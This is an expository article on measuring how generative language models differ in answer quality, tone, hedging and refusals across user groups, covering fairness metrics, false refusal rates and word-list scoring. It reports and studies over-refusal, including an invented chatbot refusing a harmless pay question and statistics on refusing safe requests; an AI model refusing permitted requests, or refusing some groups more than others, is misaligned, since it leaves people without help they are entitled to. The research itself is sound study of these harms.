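# Measuring differences in quality, tone and refusals across groups in generative language models

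## What does it mean for a text generator to treat people differently?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Researchers who study the fairness of these models examine whether the text differs, in ways that matter, depending on who is asking or whom the text is about. Older fairness research dealt mostly with programs that make decisions, such as who gets a loan or whose résumé goes on to the next round. A chatbot usually writes answers rather than making such decisions, so one person can get a worse answer than another even when neither is turned down.

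Take one request: "How should I ask my manager for a raise?" Three people send it word for word, and the chatbot has each one's first name. (The people and the answers are invented.)

Tom reads: "Yes, ask for it! Look up what your role pays elsewhere, write down your best results from this year, and book half an hour with your manager. Then name the figure you want. You've earned this conversation, and it will go better than you fear. Good luck!"

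Amina reads: "You might consider checking typical pay and noting some recent results. It could then be appropriate to request a meeting and, depending on the circumstances, suggest a figure."

Mei reads: "I'm not able to advise on individual pay matters. Your HR department may be able to help."

Tom and Amina get the same advice: check the market, collect results, book a meeting and name a figure. Neither answer contains a mistake, so the standard fairness metrics, which count a classifier's errors for each group, reveal little here. Yet most people would prefer Tom's answer to Amina's, and almost everyone would prefer Amina's to Mei's.

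### Why one request gives many texts

The gap between Tom's and Amina's answers may be due to chance. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt (the text that goes into the model) can therefore produce two different answers. Each answer is one draw from the response distribution, which is the range of answers the model may give to that prompt, with their probabilities. Researchers need to compare these distributions.

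*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) considers a user who asks for 5 projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If a model picks each reading half the time, whoever asks, the user's name has no effect. Yet if we sample one answer for a woman and one for a man, a quarter of the time she will get teaching projects and he will get engineering projects, which looks like a stereotype. The reverse pair is equally likely. With the real ChatGPT, the name did affect how often each reading appeared, but when the researchers changed "5" in the request to "some", the distribution was the same for both names.

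A model's distribution of responses comes from two stages of training. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. In post-training, developers then show it good answers and reward the kinds they prefer, which shapes its answers, refusals and tone. Eloundou and colleagues compare responses to the question "What is 44:4" before and after the reward stage. Before it, a small OpenAI model's response to a user named Melissa described a ratio of adults to infants, while its response to Anthony was about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model's response to both was that 44 divided by 4 is 11. One pair of responses is weak evidence, but it illustrates what developers can change at this stage. Refusals also come largely from post-training, when developers train models to turn down unsafe requests and sometimes to decline questions when the answer would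 be uncertain.

### How a chatbot learns who is asking

An identity cue is anything in the input that suggests who the user is. The clearest is a stated fact, such as "I'm 62 and I moved here from Ghana." A name is nearly as clear, and users may give one when some chatbots ask for it at the start or when they paste in a résumé. ChatGPT also has a memory feature that carries facts from one conversation into later ones, and Eloundou and colleagues reported in 2024 that it had the user's name in about 15% of chats. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), the system stores a memory either when the user asks it to or when it picks out a detail that looks useful. OpenAI's policy prohibits storing sensitive facts such as race, religion or health unless the user requests it.

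That policy leaves many other cues in place. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user asks about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing from friends. They then used the models' internal activity and answers to determine which group each model had assigned the user to. Three small open models inferred gender and race from stereotyped items alone. For some groups, the inference persisted even when the user explicitly stated otherwise. For example, a model could classify a user as a woman after he introduced himself as a man and then talked about clothing design. These results don't establish whether larger models make the same mistake.

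Dialect and phrasing are also cues to a person's demographic group. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots before a question whose answer should not depend on identity, then checked whether the answer varied with the person's demographic group. Llama 3 (an open model from Meta) gave detectably different answers to Black and White users on a little under half of the medical questions. But the researchers chose medical questions on which the model was least certain, where its answers change most easily. The conversations also differed in both subject and style, so wording alone may not explain the result.

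Researchers isolate the effect of an identity cue by writing counterfactual prompt pairs, which make the same request and differ only in that cue. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before 30 career questions and changed nothing else. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to whole dialogues. The matched versions keep the same topic, but in one of them each of the user's turns includes a single hint, such as a food or a hobby, without naming the group.

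### Five things to measure

Length is the simplest difference. Tom got 47 words and Amina got 28. A longer answer can include more help, but length also affects how much readers trust the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answer was to be right, based on its explanation. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A group that gets longer answers may therefore trust the chatbot more without getting more accurate answers.

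Hedging is wording that signals uncertainty or caution, such as "might" or "it depends". In the same experiments, "I am not sure" left readers much less confident than "I am somewhat sure". Readers judged the model's accuracy better when its wording matched its internal confidence, so hedging is useful when the model is unsure. But Amina gets the same advice as Tom, so uncertainty doesn't justify the hedges in her answer, which give her less reason to act on it. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues separate access (whether the model answers at all) from the quality of the interaction once it does. The two models they tested, both old by now, refused nobody, so a count of refusals would have shown no difference, but the wording still differed between some identities.

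Tone is how warm, polite or encouraging an answer is. The evidence on whether a warmer tone is better for the user is mixed. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot that answered three of six questions correctly. Some participants got the same answers rewritten with emojis and an opening "Amazing question!". When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed more with the warm version. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) ran a larger experiment with 407 people, in which an assistant argued against a panel of experts over a flood-defence budget. Warmth on its own made the assistant less persuasive and had no detectable effect on people's final decisions. They also cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training a model to sound warm could lower its accuracy. What a group gains or loses from a difference in tone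 therefore depends partly on the quality of the answers.

Quality is how well an answer serves the request, including whether it is correct, complete, clear and usable by the person who asked. It probably matters most of the five and is the hardest to measure, because most open requests have no answer key. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language-model judge, a language model that grades or compares the responses of the model under test. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes a study of user names that relied on one.

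A refusal is a response that declines all or part of a request, including a deflection that gives no answer. Mei's refusal is easy to spot. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes a less obvious kind, in which the reply offers general remarks on the subject but nothing the person could act on, and contains no "I'm sorry, I can't". If Mei had been told only that pay conversations can be stressful and that many people find preparation helpful, that would also have been a refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies responses by the content they provide, regardless of any stated refusal. Some responses state a refusal but answer the request anyway, and others do the reverse.

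The obvious harm of a refusal is that the person goes without help. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 599 people through 18 exchanges each. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate. Satisfaction is not the same as benefit, since someone who acts on a false answer may be worse off than someone who got none. Explaining refusals made them more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent, which matters for any group that is refused often.

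Refusals can also do social harm. Linguists who study conversation treat a refusal as a threat to the other person's self-image, which is why people soften theirs with apologies and reasons. When Li and colleagues put 200 harmful requests to 16 models, the refusals were mostly blunt and moralizing. That tone may be defensible when the request is harmful, but someone who gets the same response to a harmless request is reprimanded as well as denied an answer.

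### Three roles for a group in a prompt

Suppose a study reports that a model is biased against older women. The experiment behind it could have used any of these prompts:

- "I'm a 60-year-old woman. How should I ask for a raise?" Here the user belongs to the group.
- "How should a manager respond when a 60-year-old woman asks for a raise?" The request mentions the group, and the user could be anyone.
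- "You are a 60-year-old woman who coaches people on their careers. How should I ask for a raise?" The model plays a member of the group.

In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) drew much the same distinction for gender, between speaking to someone, about someone and as someone. A classifier they trained to recognise the speaker's gender was right 78% of the time about speakers, but only 47% of the time about the people being discussed. Gender evidently affects text differently depending on whether the person is speaking or being discussed.

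Research on language models often uses "bias" both for how a model writes about a group and for how it treats users who belong to that group. A model could write admiringly about immigrants and still give immigrant users less thorough advice. The earlier work that Eloundou and colleagues review includes experiments of both kinds. Sheng and colleagues had models complete "The woman worked as". Cheng and colleagues told a model to imagine being an Asian woman and describe itself. Poole-Dayan and colleagues attached a description of the user to multiple-choice questions. Of these three experiments, only the last tests how a model treats the person using it.

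The roles can also overlap within one prompt. A user who writes "I'm a 60-year-old woman" both belongs to the group and mentions it, and she may well want advice that takes her age into account. Having a first name stored in the chatbot's memory is not a request for tailored advice.

### Fairness toward the user and toward others

Eloundou and colleagues define first-person fairness as fairness toward the person using the system. Third-person fairness is fairness toward people the system describes, ranks or decides about. The example of Tom, Amina and Mei concerns first-person fairness. If their manager asked the chatbot which of them deserved the raise, the example would concern third-person fairness, and the older metrics would fit better because there would be a decision to check. One conversation can involve both kinds. In an example from the same paper, Lakisha uses a chatbot to write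 a reference letter for Emily, who is affected by the letter but takes no part in the chat.

A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some groups of users than for others. The main example in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) is that models do worse for speakers of non-standard dialects in tasks such as translation, question answering and conversation. Quality also differs between languages. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites higher error rates in Swahili and Burmese for models trained mostly on English, and much lower accuracy on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic than on questions about everyday life in the United States.

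First-person fairness covers more than quality of service. If Tom asks for a story and gets a male hero, and Amina gets a female hero in an equally well-written story, neither has received worse service, though one of them might still object. A quality-of-service harm can also occur without the model inferring anything about the user. For example, a model can fail an Amharic speaker because its training data contained little Amharic. Counterfactual prompt pairs are poorly suited to studying that case because translating a request changes every word of it. A difference between the two answers could come from what the language suggests about the user, from the model's weaker command of the language, or from both.

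## Why do fairness metrics for classifiers fail on generated text?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, as when a bank's software sorts loan applications into "approve" and "reject". If the bank also knew which applicants would repay, it could count four kinds of outcome. Approving an applicant who would repay is a true positive, and approving one who would default is a false positive. Rejecting an applicant who would repay is a false negative, and rejecting one who would default is a true negative. The table of these four counts is called a confusion matrix, and most group fairness metrics compare numbers computed from it.

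### Three metrics and one loan example

Here are invented counts for 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positives (approved, would repay) | 45 | 16 |
| False negatives (rejected, would repay) | 5 | 4 |
| False positives (approved, would default) | 5 | 8 |
| True negatives (rejected, would default) | 45 | 72 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 24% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 80% |
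| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 90% | 67% |

In the formulas, Ŷ is the decision (1 for approve, 0 for reject), Y is whether the applicant would repay (1 for yes, 0 for no) and G is the applicant's group. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the probability of approval for an applicant in group A.

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The bank approves 45 + 5 = 50 people in group A and 16 + 8 = 24 in group B, so it misses parity by 26 percentage points.

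Equalized odds requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay, and also among the people who would default:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

When y = 1, this is the true positive rate, which is 45 out of 50 in group A and 16 out of 20 in group B. When y = 0, it is the false positive rate, which is 5 out of 50 in group A and 8 out of 80 in group B, or 10% in both. So the bank approves bad risks at the same rate in both groups, but it turns away good risks twice as often in group B (20%) as in group A (10%).

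Predictive parity requires an approval to be equally reliable in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Precision is the share of the people the bank approves who would repay. It is 45 out of 50 in group A but only 16 out of 24 in group B.

A better classifier would not necessarily satisfy all three. In this example, half of group A would repay but only a fifth of group B. Suppose the bank raises group B's true positive rate to 90% by approving 18 of its 20 good risks. Equalized odds now holds, but precision in group B is still only 18 out of 26, or 69%, because the 10% false positive rate applies to many more defaulters in group B than in group A. Even a perfect classifier, which approved exactly the people who would repay, would fail demographic parity because it would approve 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

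Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, review the proofs behind these conflicts and their best-known case, COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news outlet ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black people as higher risk at nearly twice the rate of white people. The developer replied that its scores were equally predictive for both groups. Both can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates, because ProPublica measured error rates and the developer measured something close to predictive parity.

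All three formulas need a decision and a group. Equalized odds and predictive parity also need the truth.

### Filling in the table for career advice

The table that works for the bank is hard to fill in for the chatbot that answered Tom, Amina and Mei when they asked how to request a raise.

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) point out in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* that early fairness research dealt with finite decisions, such as approving or denying a loan. A chatbot can produce an unlimited number of texts, and they note that the link between a generated text and any benefit to the reader is unclear. A researcher can still sort the texts into "good outcome" and "bad outcome", but then the result depends on the sorting. If a user gets sound advice in a discouraging tone, for example, the researcher has to label the outcome good or bad before applying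 the metric, although the study was supposed to find that out.

Generated text also has no correct label Y. The bank can learn the label by waiting to see who repays, but if Tom asks for a raise and gets it, that doesn't show the advice was right. He might have got the raise anyway, and a different answer might have served him just as well. Without Y, we can't identify false negatives or false positives, and we can't compute two of the three metrics.

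Auditors of a bank's classifier know its task in advance and can choose which groups to compare. A chatbot's task changes between conversations, and the groups that matter change with it. Age may matter most for career advice, and dialect for correcting a letter. Auditing combinations of groups is even harder, because six attributes with four values each give 4,096 combinations. An audit with 100 users in each would need more than 400,000 people for one task.

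Finally, the percentages in the loan table describe a particular population of applicants, but a chatbot's users and their questions change from month to month. If group A mostly asks about negotiating pay and group B mostly asks about writing a résumé, the answers they get will differ on average even if the chatbot ignores identity. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the audit is finished.

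### Perfect parity on "answered or refused"

One tempting repair is to count only whether the chatbot answered. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups ask for career advice, all of it harmless, and the chatbot answers 98 people in each group. The answer rates are equal, so demographic parity holds. Every request deserved an answer, so the true positive rate is 98% in both groups and precision is 100% in both. (The false positive rate has no value, since there was nothing the chatbot should have refused.)

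But suppose 80 people in group A got a specific plan and 18 got general remarks, while in group B 30 got a plan and 68 got general remarks. Most people would call that a large inequality, but the two-way count doesn't show it.

Grazioso and colleagues measured the same effect in ordinary classifiers. One classifier sorted people into three classes by income and education. In the class with the largest gap, the shares of men and women differed by 32 percentage points. When the same predictions were reduced to whether or not a person was in the "low income, low education" class, the gap fell to 5 points. Across their experiments, reducing the outcomes to two categories understated gaps by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, though it sometimes overstated them. They also worry that a two-category check may formally satisfy the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to examine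 possible biases but names no metric or set of outcome categories.

In the career example, using three categories (plan, general remarks, refusal) would reveal the 50-point gap. This works because demographic parity needs no correct label and can compare any measurable property of the answers, including an average score. *FairLLaVA* (2026), a study of assistants that write about images, computes a quality score for each group and takes the difference. A difference of zero could mean that every group gets equally bad text, so the study divides the overall average by one plus the gap. A model that scores 0.8 for one group and 0.6 for the other then gets 0.7 / 1.2 = 0.58, which beats a model that scores 0.3 for both. Someone who cared more about equality could choose a formula that penalises the gap more heavily.

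Truong and colleagues propose a more general condition that also works without a confusion matrix:

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

Here b is the benefit or harm a person gets, s and s′ are traits that should make no difference, such as two races, and d is whatever may justify different treatment. The condition requires the whole distribution of b to be the same for people with the same d, whether they have s or s′. If b is loan approval and d is whether the applicant would repay, this is equalized odds. If nothing justifies different treatment, it is demographic parity. For career advice, b could be the usefulness of the answer. This seems like the right way to frame the problem, but someone still has to measure usefulness and decide what belongs in d.

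### The claim that no language model can be fair

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2025) examines a range of existing technical fairness frameworks and concludes that each one either does not logically extend to general-purpose language models or is infeasible in practice. Better engineering could fix the second kind of failure but not the first.

Fairness through unawareness is the clearest example of a fairness framework that does not extend to generated text. It requires the system to work without the sensitive attribute, as when a lender deletes the "gender" column from its data. When customers alleged that the Apple Card gave wives lower credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs replied that it did not base decisions on gender. A language model learns from free text, which has no such column to delete. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a story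 in which Alice, who grew up in Portugal, has an easy time on a trip to South America. Replacing "Portugal" with "a country" removes the hint that she went to Brazil, where people also speak Portuguese. Even after such edits, the text would still contain subtler cues to its author's identity.

Their second case comes from research on search engines, where fairness also covers the producers of content. The usual goal is to give websites or businesses a fair share of visitors. This goal carries over well enough when someone asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco. But when someone asks how coffee beans are roasted, the chatbot uses content taken from websites and sends no visitors to any of them, so their shares are equal but the goal isn't met.

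Both problems affect group fairness, the family that includes the three loan metrics. A court can check a risk tool on the defendants in its district, but a general-purpose model has no comparable population on which its error rates should be equal, because a corpus of text is not a database of people. Anthis and colleagues also cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair on every population it might be used on. A loan classifier has this problem too when the bank opens a branch in a new town, but the bank can adjust it for that town, whereas one chatbot serves all the towns at once. Checking every combination of population, task and attribute is also a practical burden.

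For the remaining frameworks the obstacles are mostly practical:

- Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar outputs. Somebody has to define "similar", and it is unclear what definition would suit medical questions, cover letters and poems alike.
- Counterfactual fairness requires the output to stay the same if the person had belonged to another group. This takes a causal account of what else would have been different, which is hard to establish even for one task.
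- Fair representations require the model's internal encoding of a person to contain no trace of the sensitive attribute. But a model needs to know about pregnancy to give medical advice, and about gender to edit an email in which gender matters. Removing the information for one task and keeping it for another is, they say, infeasible with current methods.

They add that two components that are each fair can form an unfair system. This matters for products that feed one model's output into another.

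A counterfactual prompt pair that changes only the name tests something narrower than counterfactual fairness: whether the chatbot responds to the name. Had Amina been born a man, she might have had a different education, job and way of writing, so her request might have been worded differently. The narrower test is still useful, and researchers can run it without a causal model of Amina's life.

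The argument is persuasive against certifying a chatbot as fair for all users and purposes, but much weaker against measuring fairness in one use. A company that offers a career-advice chatbot to its own employees knows the population and the task, and a 30-point gap in useful answers would be worth fixing even if some other gap remained. Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluations tied to a specific context. They also say that they did not develop their claims mathematically, that new frameworks might get around the obstacles, and that they did not quantify how far a real system could partly satisfy the existing metrics. "Impossibility" in their title therefore has a looser meaning than in the theorems about loan classifiers.

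### When the person in the text is invented

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, test the classical definitions on a different task. They asked each of six language models 30 times to create a character who is a CEO in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Calling that unfair requires a figure for comparison, which could be women's share of current US chief executives (33.0%), their share of US residents (49.8%) or an equal split (50%). One could also hold that no particular share is required.

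An examination of thirteen classical fairness criteria found that none supplies a target share of women when a prompt asks a model to invent a CEO. Demographic parity, and a variant that first matches people on legitimate factors, require a group in the input, but the prompt doesn't mention one. Seven more, including equalized odds and predictive parity, also require a true outcome, and an invented CEO has no true gender. Fairness through unawareness is satisfied automatically because the prompt contains nothing about gender, even if every CEO the model generates is a woman. Individual fairness requires real people to compare, and the last two criteria require a causal model of a person who doesn't exist.

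The results depend heavily on the choice of comparison figure. In a test with 51,840 generated characters, Zheng and colleagues measured how far each model's mix of race, religion and sexual orientation was from that of the country's population, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The averages ranged from 0.51 to 0.61. When they compared the same characters with an equal split between categories, individual results rose or fell by about 0.3 on average.

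All of this concerns third-person fairness, and Zheng and colleagues describe it as a limit on where the criteria apply, not a defect in them. More of the criteria apply to real users. Tom and Amina belong to groups, so demographic parity has the group membership it needs as input, and so does the variant that matches people on legitimate factors. A counterfactual prompt pair is in effect a version of that variant, with the request as the matched factor. The seven criteria that need a true outcome still cannot be applied to open-ended advice.

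### One model, opposite verdicts

Even with an agreed metric, the result depends on the prompts. *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) tested one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 3,200 generations about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. For the group with the highest rate, words from a list of stereotypes appeared in 6.5% of texts when the model described a job applicant, 23% when it continued a story, 13% when it wrote notes on a workplace incident and 4% when it wrote a personnel memo. An auditor using a 5% threshold would pass the model on memos and fail it on stories. Repeating the same prompts with different random seeds gave rates between 9.4% and 12.5%.

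This is good evidence that the wording of a test matters, but it is limited. The figures that vary so widely measure levels of stereotyping, not differences between groups. Averaged over all the prompts, the four groups looked nearly identical. The test also covered only one small model and used a word list to grade its output.

Their complaint about refusals applies more directly to the treatment of users. They say many audits score only the generated content and drop refusals as missing data. Suppose a chatbot refuses 2% of requests from group A and 20% from group B, and its answers to the rest average 8 out of 10 for both groups. The groups look equal when refusals are dropped, but if each refusal counts as zero, group A averages 7.8 and group B 6.4.

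Vladimirova and colleagues conclude that the field's main problem is evaluation, because nobody can tell whether a fix worked when every study uses its own prompts, settings and scoring. They propose "Fairness Cards", short standard reports that state these choices, including how the study treated refusals. They concede that a developer could still pick flattering prompts and that a card cannot settle which differences are harmful. Critics could reply that biased training data is the more basic cause. Vladimirova and colleagues answer that no one can confirm that better data helped without comparable measurements. This seems right, but it makes evaluation a precondition for progress more than the source of the unfairness.

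### Where the metrics still work

These objections are all weaker when a language model does a classifier's job. Employers use models to screen résumés, for example, and this produces decisions that can be counted. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes an audit in which models evaluated invented candidates for 6,006 real job postings. The two profiles in each of its 24,024 pairs had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in having a typically Black or typically white name. According to *PopResume* (2026), real compliance audits often rely on a simple comparison of selection rates, which is a test of demographic parity. That study also separates the differences that arise from job qualifications from those that arise from stand-ins for race or gender.

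Equalized odds is harder to apply even in hiring, because nobody knows how a rejected candidate would have done in the job. An outside auditor can extend the method in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) from demographic parity to equalized odds only if they know the correct labels. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) avoids this problem by pairing a Black and a white candidate with equal qualifications and recording which one the model picks, so a consistent preference cannot come from a difference in qualifications. The models in that test could also decline to choose, an outcome that the four-cell table doesn't include.

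Questions with a known answer are the other clear case. If a model answers the same exam questions for users from different groups, researchers can directly compare its accuracy for each group. But this comparison can still reveal little. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), some questions gave too little information, so the correct response was "unknown". Most models chose it nearly every time, which left few substantive answers in which a difference between groups could appear.

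### Refusals as errors

A refusal is an outcome that researchers can count, so the confusion matrix comes back once every request has a label. Let Y = 1 if the chatbot should answer the request and Y = 0 if it should refuse, and let Ŷ = 1 if it does answer. A false refusal is then a false negative, like the bank's rejection of someone who would have repaid. The false refusal rate for group g is

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = g) = false negatives / (true positives + false negatives)

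which is one minus the true positive rate. Equal false refusal rates are therefore the y = 1 half of equalized odds. The other half compares how often the chatbot answers requests that it should have refused.

*XSTest* (2023) is a hand-written set of safe prompts that a model should not refuse, alongside a set of unsafe ones. The paper likens using the two sets to testing a classifier for both kinds of error. A typical safe prompt that sounds unsafe would be a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program.

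The denominator matters, as another pair of invented groups shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Should answer, did answer | 76 | 78 |
| Should answer, refused | 4 | 12 |
| Should refuse, did answer | 4 | 2 |
| Should refuse, refused | 16 | 8 |
| Refusals out of all requests | 20% | 20% |
| False refusal rate | 5% | 13% |

The chatbot refuses 20 requests from each group, so the overall refusal rates match. But group A sent more requests that deserved a refusal. Among the harmless requests, the chatbot refuses 4 out of 80 from group A and 12 out of 90 from group B. Counterfactual prompt pairs avoid this problem because both groups send the same requests, so the same share of each group's requests deserves a refusal.

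Published refusal rates do not always measure the same thing. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) divides refusals by all responses and counts partial refusals separately. Its prompts are harmful, so refusing is usually correct and complying is the error. A high rate for a group in that study therefore means nearly the opposite of a high false refusal rate, which *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) compares across 15 personas. Like every two-way count, the formula also ignores differences within a category, so Tom and Amina both count as true positives.

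### Who decides which requests deserve an answer

The false refusal rate depends on accurate labels, which are expensive to produce. For *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety test, two native-speaking experts labelled 10,754 prompts. Both experts labelled 500 of these, but only one labelled each of the other 10,254. *BabelSafe* (2026) used a language model to produce the labels, then paid people $12 an hour to check them, with ten people for each item. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected 15,000 ratings from 100 people for just 150 prompts.

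Careful labelling doesn't remove the disagreement either. The people who checked *BabelSafe* had a written rule and still matched its labels only 81.6% of the time. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from an existing safety dataset. They kept 72.5% of the labels, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Errors of that size could exceed the quantity being measured. If 15 of 100 prompts labelled safe are really harmful, a model that refuses only those 15 has made no mistakes but still gets a false refusal rate of 15%.

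A label based only on the request also doesn't account for what the model writes. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares such labels with two people's judgements of 1,050 requests and their responses. The labels matched one person's judgements 57% of the time and the other's 61%, mostly because models often gave safe responses to requests labelled malicious. For example, someone who asks how to pick a neighbour's lock can get a helpful reply about calling a locksmith. These mismatches mainly distort the count of wrongly answered requests, but they also show that "should answer" and "should refuse" are not the only options.

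In practice, whoever writes the policy or whoever a research team happens to hire decides, and the choice of that person is itself a fairness question. *PluriHarms* found that education and experience of toxic content helped explain who considered a prompt harmful. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites a study in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, and warns that a majority vote can erase the views of the people most exposed to a harm.

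Paired prompts reduce the effect of wrong labels, since an error affects both versions of a request and largely cancels out when researchers compare the groups. It doesn't cancel when the right label depends on the identity cue. For example, a chatbot should tell a 40-year-old how to mix a strong cocktail but probably shouldn't tell a 14-year-old, so the two prompts need different labels, and somebody has to decide at what age the label changes.

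## How are length, tone and hedging turned into numbers?

The simplest way to compare open-ended answers is to count words, and one of the most elaborate is to use a trained classifier. These measures are proxies for qualities readers care about, such as effort, confidence or respect, and each can be misleading.

### Counting words and reasons

A word count is easy to compute and hard to get wrong, but extra words can be padding. Elaboration depth is meant to count the distinct reasons in a text. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) computed it with an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Sentences go into the same cluster if their lists have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 or more, where 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. The score is the number of clusters.

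This works only if each sentence contains one reason. Tom's answer about asking for a raise has five sentences, including "Good luck!", and Amina's has two. Tom's could score 5 and Amina's at most 2, although both give the same four steps. The score also tends to rise with length, because a longer text has more sentences to cluster.

### Word lists and the Hedging Density Score

To measure hedging, researchers usually write a list of hedging words and count the matches per 100 words:

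rate = 100 × matches / words in the answer

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues scored career advice this way. If the list of hedging words includes "might" and "could", Amina's 28-word answer scores 7.1 and Tom's scores 0, which fits how the two answers read.

Veldanda's Hedging Density Score (HDS) gives more weight to stronger hedges:

HDS = sum of (weight × occurrences) over all listed phrases / words in the answer

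Words such as "uncertain", "unclear", "insufficient" and "arguably" have a weight of 3. "Might", "could", "perhaps" and "suggests" have a weight of 2, and "may", "often", "usually" and "generally" have a weight of 1. Amina's answer scores (2 + 2) / 28 = 0.14, and Tom's again scores 0.

The score can also go badly wrong. Here are two invented replies to a rejected loan applicant, each 20 words long:

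- Reply 1: "Your income was insufficient for this loan. Lenders usually ask for two years' records, and you may reapply in March."
- Reply 2: "Your income is probably too low for this loan. Maybe try again in March, when the bank will likely agree."

Most readers would call the second reply more hedged. The table shows both replies' scores on Veldanda's list and on the list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). Each match on the second list counts once.

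| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches on Veldanda's list | insufficient (3), usually (1), may (1) | none |
| HDS | 5 / 20 = 0.25 | 0 / 20 = 0 |
| Matches on the second list | may | probably, maybe, likely |
| Matches per 100 words | 5 | 15 |

Changing the list reverses the order. Veldanda's list lacks "probably", "maybe" and "likely", and it gives the top weight to "insufficient", which here states a plain fact. Removing that word would cut the first reply's score from 0.25 to 0.10. This matters for real results because "insufficient income" is an obvious phrase to use when explaining a refused loan. Both lists also count "may" in "you may reapply", where it gives permission rather than expressing doubt.

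The word "risk" causes a similar problem. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues count it as a negative word, while Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, counts it as a hedge. A neutral explanation of currency risk would therefore look discouraging in one study and unsure in the other.

Chen tested word lists on 85 interviews with four public figures. In the interviews with the investor Ray Dalio, 547 sentences contained a word from the list of certainty markers. A language model classified the same sentences by meaning and put 223 of them (41%) in a different category, usually "hedged". One of the 223 contained "never absolutely totally confident", which counted as several certainty markers. Others used "certain" to mean "particular", as in "a certain body", or softened a listed word, as in "sort of clear".

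These errors also varied with the topic. According to the word counts, Dalio sounded more certain in the months when he was more negative (a correlation of 0.85). Two established word lists, LIWC-22 and one by the linguist Ken Hyland, gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.82. With the language model's labels, the correlation fell to 0.21, too weak to distinguish from zero. The examples are convincing, though Chen had no human labels to confirm that the model was right, and unscripted speech is messier than a chatbot's prose. If a chatbot raises different topics with different people, errors that vary with the topic won't cancel out when groups are compared.

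Some errors from matching words against a fixed list can be fixed. The rules in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* ignore a match if "not" or another negation is among the three words before it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) replaces the fixed list with hedges extracted from the answers themselves. A language model then merges variants such as "suggests" and "suggesting", but keeps "not certain" and "uncertain" separate. Neither method determines whether a particular "may" is a hedge, because a person or model has to consider the whole sentence to decide that.

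### VADER and the sentiment of an answer

A sentiment score measures how positive or negative the wording is. *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) introduced a scorer for social media posts that classified the sentiment of tweets more accurately than individual human raters did (an accuracy score of 0.96 against 0.84). Researchers still use it on text it was not designed for, including the arguments about transport policy that language models wrote in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025).

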